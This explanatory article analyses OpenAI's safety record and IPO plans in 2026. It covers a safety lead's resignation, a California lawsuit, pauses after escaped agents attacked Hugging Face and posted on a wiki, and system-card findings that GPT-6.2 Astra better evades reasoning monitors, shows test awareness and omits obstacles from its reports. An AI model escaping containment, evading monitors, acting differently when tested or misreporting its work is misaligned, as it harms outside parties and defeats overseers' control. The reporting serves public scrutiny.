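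David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned at about the same time, after three and a half years. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures. Bot Mutiny was summarising reporting by TechCrunch, which did not connect his resignation with the dismissals.

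Robinson's main argument is against iterative deployment, which Altman defended at DealBook six weeks later. Robinson called it trial and error and wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" whose scale grows as AI becomes more capable. A lab could therefore do more harm each year even as it gets better at preventing failures. If it halves the number of failures in a year but the average failure becomes three times as bad, the total harm rises by half.

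OpenAI's improvements seem to have made one type of failure less severe, since the September escape was far smaller than the July attack. But two incidents are too few to establish a trend, and the agents OpenAI tests next year will be more capable.

OpenAI's reply doesn't really address Robinson's argument. He thought the danger was growing faster than the company's safeguards were improving, which can happen even if the safeguards improve every month. To refute him, OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards were improving faster than its models.

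### GPT-6.2 and the California lawsuit

In mid-November, days before DealBook, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. On 17 November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked the new Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Sol matched the overall score of September's Astra, previously OpenAI's best model, at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol came out little more than ten weeks after that model, and two of those weeks overlapped with a pause.

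OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as September's Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding tool substantially reduced these omissions.

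Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes more worrying findings from the system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The signs of test awareness make the alignment scores less reassuring, because the model could behave slightly worse in ordinary use without its scores changing.

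The second finding is awkward for OpenAI because Altman and Brockman's essay of 30 November based its first threshold on monitorability. About two weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was in some respects harder to monitor than the model before it. The release broke no rule, since no such threshold existed, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the result. But even without an agreement, Altman could have held the model back until OpenAI had better monitors. If he thought the decline was too small to matter, he could have said how large a decline would be too much.

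California sued OpenAI on 16 November, two days before DealBook. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot", which suggests it was the first clear sign of the problem. OpenAI could use Brockman's admission to argue that it didn't foresee the attack, while California could use it to argue that a company testing AI for its ability to hack should have. The state's case would be stronger if OpenAI already knew about the message boards in May.

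The suit could also reduce the financial incentive to hurry. Suppose skipping a precaution saves a lab $50 million but creates a one in ten chance of $1 billion in damage to others. A lab that never pays for the damage will skip the precaution, but one that expects to pay faces an average loss of $100 million and will take it, even if its rivals don't. Courts in California could therefore give the AI companies under their jurisdiction a stronger reason to be cautious, even if the companies make no agreement with each other.

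### Was there "a real competitive cost"?

OpenAI said on 30 November that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin. OpenAI has given no figure for lost sales, customers or research time. Its August statement described "great cost and delays to frontier research", but that was about the earlier security work.

A lab that can't run its best models will almost certainly progress more slowly, because it can't train them, test them or use them to help with research. If the leading American labs are about three months apart, in line with Amodei's estimate, eleven days is about an eighth of the gap. That is enough for a rival to notice but usually too little to change who is ahead.

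OpenAI's market position is consistent with the pauses having set it back only slightly. In mid-September, after the summer pause, Fortune wrote that Astra had helped cement the company's place at the front of the AI race. Two months later, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI second. The September pause might have contributed to that, but so might Anthropic's progress, and the leading model changes often anyway. Eleven more days of sales would have brought in revenue but would not have raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score.

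The pause also prevented some costs. If OpenAI had kept running agents through a known gap in its network, another break-in could have driven away customers and brought more lawsuits. A fair estimate would subtract those savings from the losses, which could leave a net loss close to zero. The claim is believable if "real" means more than zero, but OpenAI has published too little to show that the pause was a large sacrifice.

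### Could Altman simply slow down?

The day after Altman and Brockman's essay, Landymore (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman's worry about the speed of AI belonged in a satirical newspaper, and sarcastically wished that somebody had the power to act on it. The two pauses show that OpenAI's leaders can stop its most advanced work within days when they want to.

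Altman's best reply is that a lone lab's pause does little about the danger from other labs. That is true, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's, and OpenAI didn't need any rival's agreement to contain them. If three labs each have a 2% chance of a serious escape in any month, the chance of at least one escape is 5.9%. If one lab pauses, that chance falls to 4%, a reduction of about a third for as long as the pause lasts.

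The danger returns when the lab restarts, unless the lab has used the pause to make its work safer. If it has halved its own risk to 1%, the monthly total stays at 4.9% instead of returning to 5.9%. In this example, the lasting benefit comes entirely from what the lab fixed, so a short pause that fixes a serious weakness can be worth more than a long one that fixes nothing. OpenAI's summer pause probably had some lasting benefit, although it did not close the gap that an agent found in September.

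The reply works better for the decision to release GPT-6.2. Anthropic already offered a higher-ranked model, so customers would have had access to that level of ability even if OpenAI had held back Astra. But holding it back would have kept a model that is better at evading monitors out of OpenAI's products and given researchers more time to build monitors that could catch it.

There is also little evidence about how rivals react. Two months after OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks, and Amodei gave his own reasons for it. The delay is about four times as long as OpenAI's pause but narrower, because it affects only the pretraining of one model. Neither company has shown what it would do if safety required it to stop for a year, when a rival's progress would matter most.

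OpenAI resumed work within weeks both times, so Altman hasn't yet had to choose whether to continue without a safety case or lose OpenAI's lead for good. His September standard would require him to give up the lead. It would be easier to believe he would if OpenAI had said before training GPT-6.2 what result would make it stop.

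## Has OpenAI announced plans to go public?

Yes, but it hasn't set a date. On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, a share-offering document, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ahead of any public filing. In *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), the company said it had "not decided on timing yet" and thought an initial public offering (IPO) might be a while off. By early December, its leaders were talking about an IPO in 2027.

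OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the document since. On 2 December, Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) compared the two companies' losses, using Anthropic's SEC filings for its figures but having to rely on press reports for OpenAI's.

Going public could affect the pressure Altman described at DealBook. Public shareholders might push OpenAI to move faster, or their money might let it wait.

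### What the filing commits OpenAI to

OpenAI's confidential filing doesn't oblige it to sell any shares, and it can drop the plan without making its accounts public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026) explained that such a filing lets regulators review a company's finances before investors see them. SEC staff read the draft and ask for corrections or more detail, often several times. They check whether it tells investors what they need to know, not whether the shares are a good buy.

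If OpenAI goes ahead, it must publish the S-1 at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings where executives pitch the shares to large investors. The SEC then has to declare the S-1 effective. OpenAI and its banks set a price, and trading usually starts the next day.

Anthropic has just been through these steps. It filed on 1 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (2026). It published its prospectus on 26 October and began trading on 19 November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The private stage took 147 days and the public stage 24. If OpenAI's public stage also took 24 days, it would have to publish its prospectus by 6 June 2027 to start trading by the end of that month. Before publishing, it would need to add newer accounts to its draft.

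Because the private stage takes months, a company that waits for a good moment before filing may miss it. OpenAI gave much the same reason for filing. It wrote that filing gave it the option to list sooner, though some things it wanted to do, which it didn't name, would probably be easier as a private company. It announced the filing only because it expected the news to leak. The announcement cites Rule 135, which lets a company give brief notice of a planned offering without legally offering the shares for sale, so the lack of details about price and size means very little.

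### Why 2027?

On 10 June, two days after the announcement, news emerged that Altman had told staff to expect a listing "within the next year" (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO 'Within the Next Year'*, 2026). In August, the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*, 2026). Brockman said publicly on 4 November that the company would be ready to go public in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

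In the most recent report, on 1 December, the Financial Times cited unnamed sources as saying that OpenAI had moved its planned listing to the first half of 2027, according to Radar Digital. The headline calls the change a postponement, but a listing by early June would still meet the timetable Altman reportedly gave his staff a year earlier.

Altman has ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026 and linked the timing to safety. On 11 September, he told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. He said OpenAI had work to do on safety, alignment and cooperation with governments, and felt no pressure to list.

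But OpenAI was reportedly already considering a delay before most of the events that worried people in September. On 25 June, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, the New York Times reported that the company was leaning towards going public in 2027. Ma writes that a major consideration was SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, whose shares had jumped after it listed that month and then fallen quickly. The offering raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), although other outlets put it at $85 billion.

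Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI had been preparing for a listing as early as the autumn and that Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. The company's advisers urged caution after SpaceX's shares fell, but Altman told them that a lower target was a nonstarter. If this account is right, OpenAI first considered a delay because of the price it could get.

Safety may have become a good reason to wait by September. A company investigating escaped agents has little time to prepare a share sale, and Friar's "if not sooner" suggests that going public in 2026 was still possible in August. But OpenAI had probably given up less than Altman's explanation implies, since it might have waited anyway. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether it was easier to talk about an apocalyptic future than about present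 concerns. Investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and were still waiting to cash out.

### Would a listing add to the pressure?

OpenAI will need a lot of outside money whether or not it lists. It could use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information that Radar Digital cites. In September it set out to raise $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that it later cut the target to $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments. It also lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion. It had received about $11 billion by 6 November.

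According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, people familiar with the round called it an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO. At the rate of spending expected for 2027, the full $20 billion would last only six months.

A stock market listing can raise much more. Anthropic sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares in its offering, at $83 each, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. That brought Anthropic about $79 billion before fees, which would cover OpenAI's expected cash needs for almost two years at the 2027 rate. A lab with two years of money can hold back a risky model more easily than one that has to impress investors again in six months. A listing could relieve some of the pressure on OpenAI, unless the company spent the extra money on moving faster.

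Private investors can be demanding too. Some are frustrated by how little OpenAI discloses about its finances and worried about how quickly it spends cash, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". A rival's listing can evidently add to the pressure on OpenAI even while OpenAI is private.

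OpenAI has also given its investors a revenue forecast of $105 billion for 2027, three times its estimate for 2026, which leaves little room for delay. If revenue grew steadily at that rate, delaying all of the growth by a month would reduce the 2027 figure by about 9%, or $9 billion. Pausing work on one model would cost less, because OpenAI could keep selling its existing products.

If OpenAI were listed, its quarterly results would make such a shortfall public. Suppose a model needs three more weeks of safety work and the quarter ends in two. Any company that waits loses three weeks of sales from the model, but a listed company may also miss its forecast for the quarter. Its share price could then fall, which would make staff who hold shares poorer and new capital more expensive. Managers would have an extra reason to finish the safety work in two weeks.

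This is an inference about incentives, and there is little direct evidence from frontier labs. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its training delay, but the delay was short and the company was doing well. Google and Meta have had public shareholders for much longer, but their founders hold shares with extra votes, which protects managers from impatient investors.

#### What OpenAI would have to disclose

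A listing would force OpenAI to publish audited accounts and regular reports on its main risks. In September, OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier, Landymore reports. If a listed company published figures that wrong, people who bought shares before the correction might sue.

The same threat could make OpenAI more open about safety. If it told shareholders that its agents were securely contained while knowing that one had escaped, the shareholders could sue over their losses when the truth came out. That would give OpenAI a stronger reason to report incidents such as its agents' posts on the German wiki, which it acknowledged only after outside researchers found them.

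But securities law protects people who buy shares, so it mostly covers information that would affect an investor's decision. A brief escape that did no damage might be a valuable warning to other labs but too minor for OpenAI to have to report to shareholders. Lawyers might also advise executives to say less about risks in public, because any reassuring statement could later be cited in a lawsuit. Disclosure to investors would help, but it wouldn't replace the common rules on incident reporting that OpenAI has asked for.

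### Who could choose safety over profit?

OpenAI's board of directors could lawfully accept lower profits to make a model safer, before or after a listing. The company that filed, OpenAI Group PBC, is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

Directors of an ordinary company also have a good deal of freedom, and could delay a dangerous model on the grounds that a catastrophe would be terrible for shareholders. But a public benefit corporation's directors have a clearer legal basis for caution that would cost shareholders money even in the long run.

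OpenAI's governance rules go further than Delaware law requires. When the company restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed the restructuring, announced that on safety and security issues the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Foundation committee can also stop a model's release.

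If those terms survive a listing, people who buy OpenAI shares on the stock market won't be able to replace its board. OpenAI could try to renegotiate the terms before then, and the public S-1 would have to disclose any important change.

Altman has defended this structure. He told Fortune that OpenAI had put up with its complications for years, and that the current moment was "kind of why". Ma reported him saying that OpenAI's mission sometimes called for choices that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". That is a reasonable argument for keeping the Foundation in charge after a listing. Altman couldn't guarantee such decisions by himself, since the board can overrule or dismiss him.

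Legal authority may not be enough, though. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but agreed within five days to reinstate him after nearly all the staff threatened to leave and major investors pressed for his return. After a listing, employees could watch the value of their shares change every day, and many might object if the board held back a profitable model for a year. The Foundation is also not very independent of the company. When the new structure took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

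#### Could shareholders sue over a pause?

A listing would make it much easier for shareholders to sue if they think the directors have failed to balance the interests they are supposed to balance. In a Delaware public benefit corporation, the people suing must together own at least 2% of the shares while the company is private. Once it is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

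At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% of OpenAI would be worth $25 billion. Only a few very large investors, perhaps acting together, could bring such a lawsuit today, but after a listing one moderately wealthy shareholder could do it alone. A shareholder who thought the board had neglected the public could also sue, so these lawsuits wouldn't always push OpenAI to move faster.

Shareholders would rarely win a lawsuit against a careful board. Delaware law protects the directors' balancing decision if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a conclusion that a person of sound judgment could approve. A pause to fix a known gap in a sandbox would easily meet that test. But shareholders who disliked the pause could sell their shares much faster than they could sue, and if enough of them sold, the falling share price would put pressure on the directors even though their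 decision was legal.
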